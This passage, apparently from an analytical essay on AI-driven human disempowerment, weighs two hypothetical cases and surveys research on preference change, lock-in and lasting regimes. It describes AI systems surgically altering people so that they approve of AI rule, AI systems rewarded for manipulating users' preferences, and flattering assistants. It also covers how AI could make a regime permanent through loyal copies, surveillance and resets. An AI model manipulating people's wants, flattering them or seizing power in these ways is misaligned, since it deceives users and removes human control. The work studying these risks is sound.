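| Hers afterwards | 5 | 9 | Kept |
| The sum of both | 13 | 11 | Free |

The result of the sum depends on how the ratings are weighted and scaled, even though adding them looks like a fair compromise. If the earlier ratings have weight w and the later ones 1 − w, the free life scores 5 + 3w and the kept life scores 9 − 7w, so the free life wins only if w is above 0.4. Someone might weight the ratings by how long she holds them, so that if she has the operation at 30 and dies at 100, w is 0.3 and the kept life wins by 6.9 to 5.9. The AI systems could then make the operation look better just by keeping her alive longer. Adding also assumes that a point means the same before and after the operation. If the operation doubled the strength of her feelings, her later ratings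 would be worth 10 and 18 in the old units, and with equal weights the kept life would win by 20 to 18.

Using only her later ratings is worse. Suppose the AI systems would rather put her in a bare cell, which she would originally have rated 0, and a stronger operation would make her rate it 10. By her later ratings, the cell is better than the comfortable life she would rate 9 after the milder operation. Under this rule, any outcome counts as good if it includes making people approve of it, regardless of how they live.

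This doesn't mean that earlier ratings should always take priority. A heavy drinker could give the same four ratings, with drinking at 8 and sobriety at 2 before treatment, and drinking at 5 and sobriety at 9 afterwards. Most people would go by the ratings she gives when sober.

Many people in the two cases have no earlier ratings. The young in Case B have always approved, and the shipping owner in Case A grew up with the wants she has now. An assessor can only ask what they would have wanted after a different upbringing, and the answer depends on which upbringing the assessor imagines.

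### Adaptive preferences

Philosophers and economists debated a version of this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. An **adaptive preference** is one that a person forms by adjusting to a restricted set of options. The process is called sour grapes, after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are not worth having. Elster's *Sour grapes*, a chapter of his 1983 book of the same name, uses the fable to criticize utilitarianism. If satisfied wants are all that count, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he can't have them, so it is hard to justify keeping them from him by appealing to what he wants.

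Neither test case quite fits the fable. The owner in Case A can legally have the grapes but has never felt like reaching for them. The people in Case B really can't have power, but AI systems removed their desire for it, whereas the fox talked himself out of his. Elster opens his chapter with a remark by S.-C. Kolm that the fox's attitude would be good Buddhism if he hadn't reached it by deceiving himself about the grapes. A Buddhist sees the grapes as they are and gives up the desire. By that standard the people in Case B are closer to Buddhism than the fox is, because they have no illusions, but they never did the training a Buddhist does to give up desire.

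Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* distinguishes two objections to adaptive preferences. Elster objects that they are not autonomous. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who judge how well people live by their capabilities (what they are really able to do and be), worry that contentment can hide deprivation. For example, a woman who has never been to school, and long ago stopped minding, may tell a survey that she is satisfied. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes this worry as a widely voiced reason not to measure well-being by happiness.

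Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, holds that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. Her list of central capabilities includes things that many women throughout history have not wanted for themselves. She knows that this sounds paternalistic, and part of her answer is that governments should give people the capability and let them decide whether to use it. For example, a woman must be able to vote even if she chooses not to.

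By that answer, Case B is wrong because people lack the capability itself. Case A is less clear. The owner has the right to refuse a plan and doesn't use it, which seems to be the freedom Nussbaum wants to protect. However, Nussbaum admits that her standard for choice is demanding, since it requires an active and critical use of reason that many actual lives don't contain. An owner who has never questioned a plan may not meet it. But a stricter standard would also require Nussbaum to tell more contented people that they haven't really made a choice.

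Critics object to discounting people's preferences in this way. Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. A violinist who loses the use of a hand and comes to love conducting has adapted to a smaller set of options, but it would be silly to tell her she doesn't really love it. If outsiders are allowed to discount what contented people say, they can also discount any answer they dislike. The AI systems in Case B could even accuse the people who resented them of sour grapes, claiming that humans had learned to praise independence only because nobody had ever been able to look after them properly.

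### Addicts and future selves

Derek Parfit's best-known example of an unwelcome desire is in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. If you accept, you will wake every morning for the rest of your life with a very strong desire for another dose. The dose gives no pleasure, but going without it would soon become extremely painful. You will have an ample supply, so you needn't worry about this.

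Over forty years that makes about 14,600 strong desires, all satisfied. A theory that adds up satisfied desires implies that the drug would greatly improve your life. Parfit thought this was wrong and, as Heathwood (2020) explains in a guide to the book, preferred "global" theories to these "summative" ones. A global theory counts only what a person wants for her life as a whole, or for a large part of it, and hardly anyone wants to spend her life addicted to a drug, even with a steady supply.

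The global theory works for the drug because the addict can still step back and wish her mornings were different. The operation in Case B changed what people want for their lives as a whole, so they can't step back in the same way. Case B counts as bad under the theory only if the assessor uses the preferences people had before the operation, and the theory doesn't require her to use those.

The drug example also shows that creating a desire should be judged separately from satisfying it. Someone who addicts you to a drug wrongs you again if he then withholds it. Similarly, an assessor can condemn the operation and still think that people who now rate the kept life at 9 should be able to go on living it. Restoring their old wants by operating on them again without asking would repeat what the AI systems did.

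The philosopher Richard Pettigrew came to the subject when deciding whether to adopt a child. His values at the time might favour staying childless, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) rejects several solutions, including the idea that each person has one true set of values underneath the changing ones. His own solution, which he explains most plainly in the blog post *Choosing for changing selves I*, is to treat himself as a collective of past, present and future selves and to choose on behalf of them all. He does this by taking a weighted average of their values, much like the weighted sum for the woman in Case B.

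The averaging method suits a would-be parent because he decides for himself and has no interest in rigging the result. In Case B, the AI systems decide which later self will exist, and that self's preferences then count toward the average, so the systems can rig the result by creating a self that favors it. An assessor could give no weight to selves that somebody else created by manipulation, but she would then need a way to determine which changes count as manipulation, and averaging doesn't provide one.

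In a later paper, Pettigrew addresses a smaller version of this problem. A nudge steers people by how options are presented, without forbidding any of them. By one popular test, a nudge is legitimate if the people it steered approve of it. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein pointed out that this test often fails when a nudge leads to an experience that transforms someone's values, since she may approve afterwards only because the nudge changed her. Pettigrew looks for a replacement test based on his averaging method. The approval in Case B has the same defect, and in that case changing the preferences was the whole purpose.

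### Four ways to test a change

An assessor who wants to accept the sober drinker's new preferences but not the kept woman's has to find a relevant difference between the two cases. She could look at what people would want on reflection, at how the change happened, at whether they can still change their minds, or at how good the resulting life is.

Under the **informed reflection** test, a preference counts if the person would keep it after thinking carefully with all the relevant facts. This rules out the fox's changed preference, because he would want the grapes again if he tasted one, but not those of the people in Case B, who are already well informed. Krook borrows a second-order question from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt: does the person want to have this want? That doesn't help in Case B either, because the operation also made people want to have their new preference.

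The test would work if reflection began from values that the operation had not changed, but choosing those values is most of the decision. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar objection to every attempt to correct people's preferences. Someone has to decide what counts as full information or as a distorting condition, and that judgement comes from outside the preferences. In Case A, the relevant facts might include what it is like to run a company without an adviser. The owner could learn that only by doing it for years, and by then she might have changed for other reasons.

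One test is whether the preferences were changed by an acceptable process. A recovered drinker usually agreed to her treatment. The AI systems in Case B changed people's brains without asking them or giving them reasons, so the first generation's approval clearly fails the test. But their grandchildren inherited the changed preferences, as everyone inherits a temperament. An assessor could say that the original wrong carries over, but she should be careful, because many people now living practise a religion that was forced on their ancestors, and few of us would ignore their religious wishes for that reason.

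The owner in Case A passes the test if only lies or surgery can make an upbringing unacceptable. But hers may also be unacceptable if her teachers never let her make a mistake or see how anyone lives without an adviser. An acceptable process can still produce a bad result, because honest argument could lead people to a dreadful society.

**Room to revise.** On this test, a change in preferences is acceptable if people could still turn against it. The test is attractive because the assessor need not decide which values are right. Case B fails if nothing people there could read, hear or live through would weaken their approval. Case A may pass because nobody has tampered with the owner's ability to change her mind, though she has no occasion to use it.

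People admire some commitments for being unshakeable. A mother who could not stop loving her child is not a victim, and neither is a man whom no argument could persuade to torture someone. Fixed approval becomes suspect when it is used as evidence. The mother's love, for example, is not evidence that her child is well behaved, because she would love the child either way. Suppose ordinary people approve of a good arrangement 80% of the time and of a bad one 20% of the time. An assessor who starts out 50% confident that an arrangement is good should become 80% confident after hearing one of them approve. The altered people in Case B would approve in either case, so their approval should leave her at 50%, however many of them she hears from.

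A strict desire theorist will reject this, because she thinks wanting a life is part of what makes it good, not just evidence that it is good.

The assessor can apply an objective list, such as Nussbaum's, regardless of what people want. Krook uses a simpler standard, that no reward can make up for lost autonomy. He discusses the defenders of American slavery, who claimed that the slaves were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that "slaves sing most when they are most unhappy". Krook concludes that nobody in captivity can be truly happy.

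Douglass showed that the slaveholders had the facts wrong, but that doesn't settle what to say about people who really are content, as people in both test cases are assumed to be. Krook must also claim that their lives would still be bad, and most of his readers will already agree or disagree with that. An objective standard gives the firmest verdict on Case B, but a billion people there would dispute that verdict.

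| Test | Case A | Case B | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed reflection | Probably passes | Passes | An operation can change the values people reflect with |
| Acceptable process | Passes, unless the upbringing was too narrow | First generation fails; later ones unclear | Ignores how good the result is |
| Room to revise | Passes on paper | Fails if nothing could shake the approval | Also condemns some admirable commitments |
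| Objective standard | Depends on whether an unused right is enough | Fails if the standard includes power over one's life | Overrules what people sincerely say |

For its first victims, the operation in Case B fails almost any test that doesn't rely on their present judgement. Case A doesn't clearly fail any test. Someone who distrusts the owner's wants will probably have to combine two tests and argue that the owner's narrow upbringing has left her with a right to refuse that she can't really use.

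### Whether our own values deserve more trust

A resident of Case B could answer that we didn't choose our values either, so if unchosen preferences don't count, neither do ours. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) traces our values to natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry, which prevents a mistake that selection would otherwise eliminate by killing the animal. Human likes and dislikes began in the same way, and parents, schools and advertisers then shaped them.

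It would be a mistake to trust our love of independence just because it is natural. Bostrom and Ord (2006) point out in *The Reversal Test* that evolution favours whatever spreads genes, which may include cruelty and cheating, and that a taste for sugar that once kept people alive now makes them ill. Still, we have a reason to trust our wants a little more than those of the people in Case B, even though neither set was chosen. The AI systems designed those people to approve of AI rule, and would have got that approval however badly they ruled, whereas evolution didn't design us to approve of evolution.

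The resident might also say that we simply prefer what we are used to. Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs. They describe a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Offered six combinations of price and reliability, 60% of the group with the more reliable supply and 58% of the other group chose the combination they already had. Under 6% of each group chose what the other group had.

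Bostrom and Ord's **reversal test** is meant to expose status quo bias. If someone thinks that raising and lowering some quantity would both be bad, she has to explain why the present level is the best one nearby. If she can't, she may just be attached to the status quo. Their main example is intelligence. People who fear the effects of making everyone cleverer rarely want to make everyone duller, and Bostrom and Ord think these people have no good explanation for preferring the present level.

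In Case B, the quantity to test might be how readily people put up with having little power, which the AI systems raised a great deal. Anyone who accepts what Sen and Nussbaum say about adaptation can pass the test by answering that it would be good to lower this readiness below today's level, because on their view many poor people and many women already put up with too much. Bostrom and Ord allow for such cases. They think the philosopher Michael Sandel may pass, because he objects to parents gaining more influence over their children's traits and seems to think that they already have too much. A critic of Case A can pass in the same way if she thinks ordinary people today have too little say over the economy.

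The present level of tolerance for authority is harder to defend, but there is some case for it. People who tolerated no authority could hardly run even a village hall, while those who tolerated anything would have no defence against a bad ruler. The best level is therefore probably somewhere in between, though this doesn't show that it is the present one.

Bostrom and Ord also have a stronger version, the **double reversal test**. Suppose a poison in the water makes everyone slightly duller, and a permanent gene therapy restores them. Years later the poison clears, so people will become cleverer than they ever were. Nobody would put the poison back to prevent this. But then the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

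Suppose the poison instead makes people furious at every rule, and a permanent therapy calms them to normal. When the poison clears, they will be more docile than people are today. Many of us would want to undo at least part of the therapy, and that wouldn't be absurd. So the argument that works for intelligence doesn't carry over to docility. Bostrom and Ord make a similar point about height. If a natural cause were making everyone shorter, we might take growth hormone to offset it, and we might well stop once the cause had gone.

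Bostrom and Ord note that the test is less decisive about very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a best point. The change in Case B is about as large as such a change could be. The test also covers only consequences, so it does not settle whether anyone may operate on people without their consent. It is more useful against a critic of Case A who dislikes every step away from the present, however small.

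### AI systems that change the wants they serve

Anyone who builds an AI system to satisfy people faces the same choice, because the system may change what those people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) sets out the problem mathematically.

The standard model is a Markov decision process. At each step a system in state s takes an action a, moves to a new state s′ and collects a reward R(s, a, s′). Training looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. One fixed function R represents what the person wants. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions R_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change θ as well as the world, so different versions of the person may score the same step differently.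 If no policy is best by the standards of every version of her that could arise, they call the problem normatively ambiguous, and somebody has to decide which version's scores to use.

In their simplest example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently scores the conspiracy theories at −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer who scores them at 100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them loses 100 at the first step and gains it back at the second, so from the third step on it has a higher total than if it had left him alone.

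The woman in Case B fits the same pattern. Suppose the operation takes a year to work. Over n years, a free life without the operation earns 8n points. A kept life earns 2 in the first year and 9 in each later year:

2 + 9(n − 1) = 9n − 7.

This is more than 8n once n is above 7, so a system that plans up to seven years ahead gains nothing from the operation, while one that plans eight or more years ahead will carry it out. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a model with two cognitive states and no way back from the second. In that model, a system that adds up scores as they come will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the long-run average score is higher afterwards, as it is here, where the score rises from 8 to 9.

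They compare eight rules for choosing whose scores to use. The second column below applies each one to the woman before her operation.

| Rule: whose scores count | What the AI system does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time: hers at each moment | Operates, if it plans more than seven years ahead | Rewards changing people |
| Final: hers at the end | Operates | Rewards it even more |
| Initial: hers at the start | Leaves her free | Can hold people to wants they would have outgrown |
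| Natural shifts: those she would have had without the AI system | Leaves her free, if she wouldn't have changed anyway | Gives up on helping people improve their wants |
| Constrained real-time: hers at each moment, but without altering how her wants develop | Leaves her free | Often allows nothing but inaction |
| Myopic: hers now, for the next step only | Leaves her free | Makes systems less capable, and they may still change people |
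| Privileged: those of one "correct" version of her | Depends on the version | Somebody has to pick the version |
| ParetoUD: no version of her may do worse than under inaction | Leaves her free | Often allows nothing but inaction |

Several of these eight rules resemble the tests for people. The privileged rule, for example, expresses an objective standard, or informed reflection, in mathematical form. Pettigrew's average is not among the eight, though a designer could add it.

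Carroll and colleagues think existing systems come closest to the worse rules. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time roughly follows the real-time rule. A chatbot trained on people's ratings of finished answers roughly follows the final rule, which may help explain why chatbots flatter users. Making systems plan less far ahead is only a partial cure, because a system that looks one step ahead has an incentive to use clickbait, which it would lose if it could predict that users would stop trusting it.

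Serving a person's initial preferences also has dangers. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI system pushes him into that life, he comes to hate it, and the system keeps encouraging him because it still follows his original preferences. Under the same rule, if Bob is already a believer when the system first learns his preferences, the system keeps him one and pulls him back if he starts to doubt.

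The last rule in the table, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, is the most cautious. It would have prevented the operation in Case B, because the unaltered woman prefers 8 to 2. But once she has had the operation, it would also prevent a cure, because inaction then means leaving her in the kept life, and her altered self prefers 9 to 5. The rule protects whichever arrangement is already in place, so the outcome depends heavily on who acts first. In Case A it is unclear what inaction would mean, since no owner has ever lived without an adviser.

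Carroll and colleagues also note that the same mathematical example can seem to show harmful influence under one story and welcome influence under another, as with the drinker and the kept woman. So a better formula can't settle the matter by itself. Better measurement wouldn't remove the difficulty either, because it arises even when their model assumes that the system already knows what every version of a person wants. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wants are changing without any theory of how to do it.

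In later work, Edelman and colleagues blame the way engineers represent preferences. A ranking shows that someone puts her career above her relationships, but not whether that comes from ambition or from pressure. It records a society's turn against slavery as just another shift in taste. They want models that include people's reasons, so that a system could distinguish a change someone would endorse after thinking it over from one caused by manipulation. They call these thick models of value, and admit that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

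A record of people's reasons might help in Case B. The people who resented the AI systems could say why, but the operation made them approve without giving them a reason. However, a more careful operation could have supplied reasons too. The owner in Case A probably has many reasons for signing, but she learned them from the systems that write the plans.

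## Judging whether the state would be permanent

The shipping owner's grandchildren will learn their reasons from the same systems. If every later generation does too, nobody in Case A may ever want to change the arrangement. If one generation doesn't, the arrangement could prove temporary. So far an assessor can only say that each case would be a catastrophe if it lasted, and she still has to judge whether it would.

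### Why duration matters so much

Suppose people could otherwise live well on Earth for another billion years, roughly as long as the planet may stay habitable. Case A would spoil a millionth of that future if it lasted a thousand years and humanity then recovered everything it had lost, but it would spoil the whole future if it lasted the full billion years.

A small chance that the state would last a very long time can add more to its expected length than a large chance that it would end much sooner. If an assessor gives Case A a 99% chance of lasting a thousand years and a 1% chance of lasting a billion, its expected length is about ten million years, nearly all of which comes from the 1% chance.

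Strict permanence may also be the wrong standard. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls a development a "grand challenge" if how it is handled changes the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the difference in value between painless extinction and the best outcome people could achieve. A worldwide tyranny would count even if there were still a very small chance of revolution. Case A could count for the same reason, even if a mass refusal to sign would end it.

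A temporary state can also do permanent damage. The same paper suggests that star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, partly because a defender could surround its system with dust that would destroy anything arriving at close to the speed of light. If so, whoever settles a star system first may keep it indefinitely. Owners who regained control of the Earth after a thousand years might find that their machines' successors already held everything else. In Case B, the change to people's brains is heritable, so it could outlast the AI systems that made it.

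### How AI could keep a regime in place

Regimes have often ended because a ruler died, soldiers changed sides or a foreign power intervened. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could remove these weaknesses.

Part of the argument for permanence is that people forget what a founder meant, but a computer can preserve a description of a regime's values almost without error. It can keep several copies of the file and correct any copy that differs from the majority. Suppose each copy of a bit (a single 0 or 1) has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, independently of the others. With eleven copies, corrected once a year, the majority is wrong only if at least six flip in the same year. A billion-bit description would then have less than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of picking up a single error in a billion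 years.

A perfect text still needs someone to interpret and enforce it. Human officials grow old, and their children may not share their convictions. AI officials and soldiers wouldn't age, and a ruler who had them would need far fewer human supporters. If the AIs' values began to drift, the regime could reset them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a simple way to do this, by saving a perfectly loyal AI model and repeatedly replacing the workforce with fresh copies. If the regime governed the whole world, no rival state could invade it or show its subjects another way to live.

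Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that institutions built in this way could probably pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They mean that this would be technically feasible, not that anyone will do it. They assume that the builders can make AI systems that really hold the chosen values.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds several mechanisms that could make the state permanent. Surveillance and reliable lie detection could find dissenters before they organised. Two countries could build a treaty into their automated armies, which might keep enforcing it even after both countries regretted it. People could also alter their own minds. A believer might make herself much less able to doubt her religion, ensure she never undoes the change, and then do the same to her children.

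Case B has most of these mechanisms. The AI systems hold all the power, and the young inherit their approval. Case A has very few of them, because nobody chose its values or has orders to protect them. It would last only if the owners never wanted to end it or if refusing to sign didn't work.

### What yearly risk a permanent state would need

The arithmetic is the same as for humanity's survival after a takeover, with the regime in place of humanity. If a regime has the same chance h of ending every year, its chance of surviving t years is (1 − h)ᵗ, and its half-life, the time after which it has an even chance of having ended, is

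ln 2 / −ln(1 − h) ≈ 0.693 / h.

A regime with a 0.1% chance of being overthrown each year has an even chance of lasting about 690 years. That is long by political standards (the Soviet Union lasted about 74 years), but it is far from permanent. The regime's chance of lasting ten thousand years is about one in 22,000.

The formula can also be used to find the yearly risk, h, that a given lifespan requires. For an even chance of lasting a million years, h has to be about 0.693 / 1,000,000, or 7 in 10 million. For a billion years, it has to be about 7 in 10 billion. Nobody could confirm a rate that low by watching a regime for a few centuries, because a regime with a 0.1% yearly risk would probably survive those centuries too.

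There is good reason to doubt that the rate would be constant. The danger to the regime may be greatest in the first decades, before it has finished building its defences, and may return whenever a new technology appears. The assessor may also not know which kind of regime she is dealing with. Suppose she thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. The regime then has about a 50% chance of lasting a thousand years, because the durable kind would almost certainly survive and the other kind almost certainly would not. If she instead averaged the two risks and assumed a constant 0.5% a year, she would put the chance at less than 1%. If the regime does last a thousand years, she should conclude that it is almost certainly the durable kind.

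A regime can also end without humans recovering. In Case B, one group of AI systems might overthrow another and leave the humans in the same position. If the yearly risk of overthrow is 0.1% but only one overthrow in ten returns power to people, the half-life of their disempowerment is about 6,900 years, ten times that of a single regime.

For Case A, the assessor needs to estimate the probability that a generation produces enough owners who want to refuse, and the probability that a refusal works. If these are 1% and 10%, the chance of recovery is 0.1% per generation. With thirty years to a generation, the state's half-life is about 21,000 years. These invented numbers illustrate how Case A could last a very long time without anyone defending it.

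### Values that fall behind

Two groups of researchers have modelled how AI assistants might slow changes in people's values, or narrow those values, without anyone planning it. In the first model, each person has an assistant that learns her values and, through their conversations, pulls her back towards the values it has learned.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, represent values as points in a space. V is what a person values now, M is her assistant's picture of her values, and E is the set of values that would serve her best in current conditions. E moves as the world changes. For one person and one assistant,

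rate of change of V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

rate of change of M = λ(V − M).

The strength of the assistant's pull is α, w is how fast the person learns from experience, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture of her. If E moves at a steady speed v, her values end up trailing behind it by

(v / w)(1 + α / λ).

Without the assistant's influence, the lag is v / w. If α equals λ, the lag doubles, and if α is five times λ, it is six times as large. A stronger pull always increases the lag in this model. A faster-learning assistant reduces the lag because it pulls her towards a more recent version of herself.

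The person may not notice the problem. In the model, she uses her assistant less if M differs from V, but the distance of either from E doesn't affect her trust. She can therefore keep relying on the assistant when both of them are badly out of date, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. Flattery makes the trap harder to escape by hiding part of the difference between V and M. At the model's default sensitivity, a difference of 0.5 reduces the chance that she uses the assistant to 29%, but if flattery hides 80% of the effect, the chance is 78%.

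They also simulated a thousand people with assistants. In one run, a large, sudden shift changed which values served people well. A population whose assistants had a weak pull (α = 0.1) recovered quickly. One whose assistants had a strong pull (α = 0.5) was still badly adapted and using them heavily when the run ended, about 120 steps after the shift.

The paper describes this as value lock-in, but the two equations imply only a delay. If E moves once and then stays still, V always catches up in the end, because the pulls balance only when all three points coincide. At the default learning rates, the remaining distance eventually halves about every 32 steps with the weak pull and about every 89 with the strong one. A step has no fixed length, so the delay can't be converted into years.

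The delay gets worse if society's conditions depend on what people value. If institutions follow average opinion as fast as people learn from experience, social change runs at half its outside speed when assistants have no influence, a third when α equals λ, and a seventh when α is five times λ. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation, although change continues.

As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose an assistant that weakens its pull towards the past, and updates its picture faster, when its user falls out of step with the world. The assistant would have to measure the distance from V to E, which no real system can observe directly. The model also assumes that moving towards E is right. If society were turning against human rights, the old values would be better, and a strong pull towards them would protect people. The researchers acknowledge that their model can't distinguish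 harmful shifts from helpful ones.

The model fits Case A only loosely, because its simulated people never die or have children, while Case A develops over about three centuries. Its assistants also hold people to values that were originally their own. The shipping owner learned her earliest values from AI teachers, so an adviser that held her to those values would be holding her to what other AI systems had taught her.

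### Beliefs that echo

In the second model, from *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity, and all of them consult the same AI. Each person keeps collecting her own noisy evidence and tells the AI what she believes. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, which she takes as independent confirmation. But the result already includes her own opinion, so she counts her evidence twice. She then tells the AI that she is more confident, and the process repeats.

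Let N be the number of participants including the AI, λ₁ the AI's trust in each person, and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI. A value of 1 means trusting the other's opinion as much as one's own. (λ₁ and λ₂ are unrelated to λ in the previous model.) The group settles on the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and is certain to settle on a false answer if the product is more than 1.

This happens because each echo multiplies the weight of old opinions, while new observations only add to the evidence. If the product is 1.1, every round trip through the AI increases the weight of old opinions by 10%, so a hundred round trips multiply it by nearly 14,000. Each person makes at most a few hundred new observations in that time, and these soon stop making any difference. The early opinions that dominate were based on little evidence, so they are almost certainly a little wrong, yet the group becomes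 more and more confident in them.

The threshold is easy to reach. With a hundred people and one AI, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough. With the ten million owners in Case A, the required trust would fall to about 0.0003, though Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each individual opinion less as a group grows. They also mention forces that work against lock-in, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinions. They say nobody yet knows how these would interact with the loop.

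To see whether something similar happens with opinions expressed in words, the researchers used a small language model to simulate a hundred people and the AI authority they consulted. The four topics came from an online debating forum and included whether population decline would be good for future generations. On every topic, opinions that varied at first gathered near one end of the scale. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, so the experiment left out most of what might have kept their opinions varied.

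Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of the loop in real use. They analysed about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with OpenAI's GPT models through one website over a year. They extracted the ideas in people's messages, arranged them in a tree with related ideas close together, and measured how widely each set of messages ranged over the tree. Their main test covered only ideas about morality, politics or religion.

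If the loop exists, the range of ideas should shrink over time. It shrank among GPT-4 users but grew among GPT-3.5 users. Qiu and colleagues also expected the trend to turn downwards whenever a new version, trained on more recent human data, replaced an old one. On the main measure, this happened at all three replacements in the data. Most other influences change smoothly, so a sudden change in the trend on the day of a replacement suggests that the new version contributed to it.

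The evidence is weaker for individual users. Among the most active 1%, all six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two fell by clearly more than chance would explain, and the main measure was not one of them. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. People may instead have learned which questions each version answered well and stopped asking the others. People can also send a chatbot a narrower range of messages without their convictions narrowing, and data from one year can't show that any change was irreversible.

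The mathematical model is also about facts. In Case A the AI systems answer truthfully, so the owners could have accurate beliefs and still all want the same thing. The model is only an analogy for wants, because there may be no true answer to compare them with.

People could also come to want the same things by influencing one another. Tomašev and colleagues consider two groups whose circumstances call for opposite values, at +1 and −1. As social ties influence people more relative to what they learn for themselves, both groups move towards 0, which suits neither. The AI assistants don't contribute to this, because they end up agreeing with their users. But if developers build one set of values into every assistant, the groups become somewhat more alike even when social ties are weak.

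### Change that never stops

Preventing lock-in wouldn't by itself save what people value, because disempowerment could also be permanent in an economy whose values never settle.

A small difference in growth rates is enough to marginalize a way of life. Suppose two societies each start with half the world's wealth. One grows by 30% a year. The other spends a little more on art, leisure and caution, and grows by 29%. After three centuries the second society has about 9% of the world's wealth, and after a thousand years about 0.04%. Its way of life then has almost no influence on what happens next, even though the society grew richer the whole time and nobody attacked it.

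According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, countries that ignored safety or the welfare of digital minds during explosive growth could outgrow more careful ones, which might then lower their standards to keep up. New weapons could also make blackmail more profitable. This would favour governments that don't care about loss of life, because a government that does care can't credibly threaten to destroy many lives.

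Values can also drift for the better. A society that had locked in the values of 1700 would have kept slavery. Anyone who wants to stop values from drifting therefore has to be confident either that present values are good enough to keep or that they can prevent bad changes without also preventing good ones.

### Why preventing one danger can cause the other

Two of Assadi's three conditions for preventing an evolutionary future are a world government and strong coordination. Either would need a way to detect and punish rule-breakers, and the same powers could keep a bad government in office. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes better surveillance both as a defence against terrorists and coup plotters and as a tool for finding dissenters. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* similarly notes that totalitarians could capture monitoring systems meant to stop people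 from misusing powerful technologies.

Bryan Caplan developed this objection in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2005), he argues that a totalitarian state, which tries to control the whole of its subjects' lives, lasts only if each generation of leaders passes power to believers. This is difficult while free countries exist, because a state that falls behind them is in danger, and to keep up it has to expose its future leaders to outside influences that may destroy their faith in the system. A world government would remove that difficulty, so Caplan calls movement towards one the great political danger. He considers the great technological danger to be anything that helps solve the problem of succession, and AI rulers that never died would solve it completely.

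Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more (Econlib, 2008). He admits that this involves guesswork. If such a government had a constant 0.1% yearly chance of falling, it would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, so his figure would imply about a 14% chance that one arises. Someone who accepted that 14% but thought AI would make the government nearly indestructible would put the chance of it both arising and lasting close to 14% instead of 5%.

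Caplan's argument doesn't show that a world government would be a mistake. Suppose unrestrained competition has a 30% chance of ruining the future, and a world government would reduce that to 10% but has a 15% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes can't both happen, the total risk falls from 30% to 25%. If the chance of tyranny is instead 25%, the total rises to 35%. The decision depends on how these risks compare, which nobody can judge with much confidence, and on whether tyranny would be worse than a future that competition had left without value.

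A government could try to avoid both dangers by making its procedures permanent and leaving its values open to change. Its constitution might limit harmful competition but require a free vote every fifty years on whether to continue. That would be safer than a permanent set of goals, but only if somebody stopped the government from shaping the voters between votes.

### Reasons to doubt permanence

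So far, totalitarian states have not lasted. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual causes of their fall. 80,000 Hours doesn't think a lasting totalitarian regime is particularly likely, because such a regime would have to solve serious technical problems and overcome resistance from its own citizens and the rest of the world.

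The historical record is less reassuring than it looks, because AI might remove most of the causes that ended past regimes. But AI regimes may also fail in ways no human regime could, and nobody has seen one fail yet.

One of these ways is a shared flaw. The calculation about eleven copies assumed that errors were independent, which is reasonable for damage to individual disks but not for the behaviour of identical AI systems. If one copy of a loyal AI soldier has a weakness that an enemy can exploit, every copy has it, and a single attack could turn the whole army against the regime. The regime could reduce this danger by using several different designs, but AI systems with different designs might disagree about what the regime's values require.

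Resets also have a drawback, because an AI official restored from an old copy loses everything it learned after the copy was made. It can read the records, but it has to interpret them afresh, and new circumstances may lead even a perfect copy to unexpected conclusions. For example, a rule about protecting "citizens" doesn't specify whether a copied mind counts as one. Letting officials learn from such cases risks drift, but a regime may handle new problems badly if it keeps erasing what they learn.

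The founders might also mistakenly store something close to their values at the start, rather than the values themselves, and the system would then preserve the mistake perfectly. The error could shorten the regime's life if it made the regime neglect its own defence, but it could also create a permanent state that nobody wanted.

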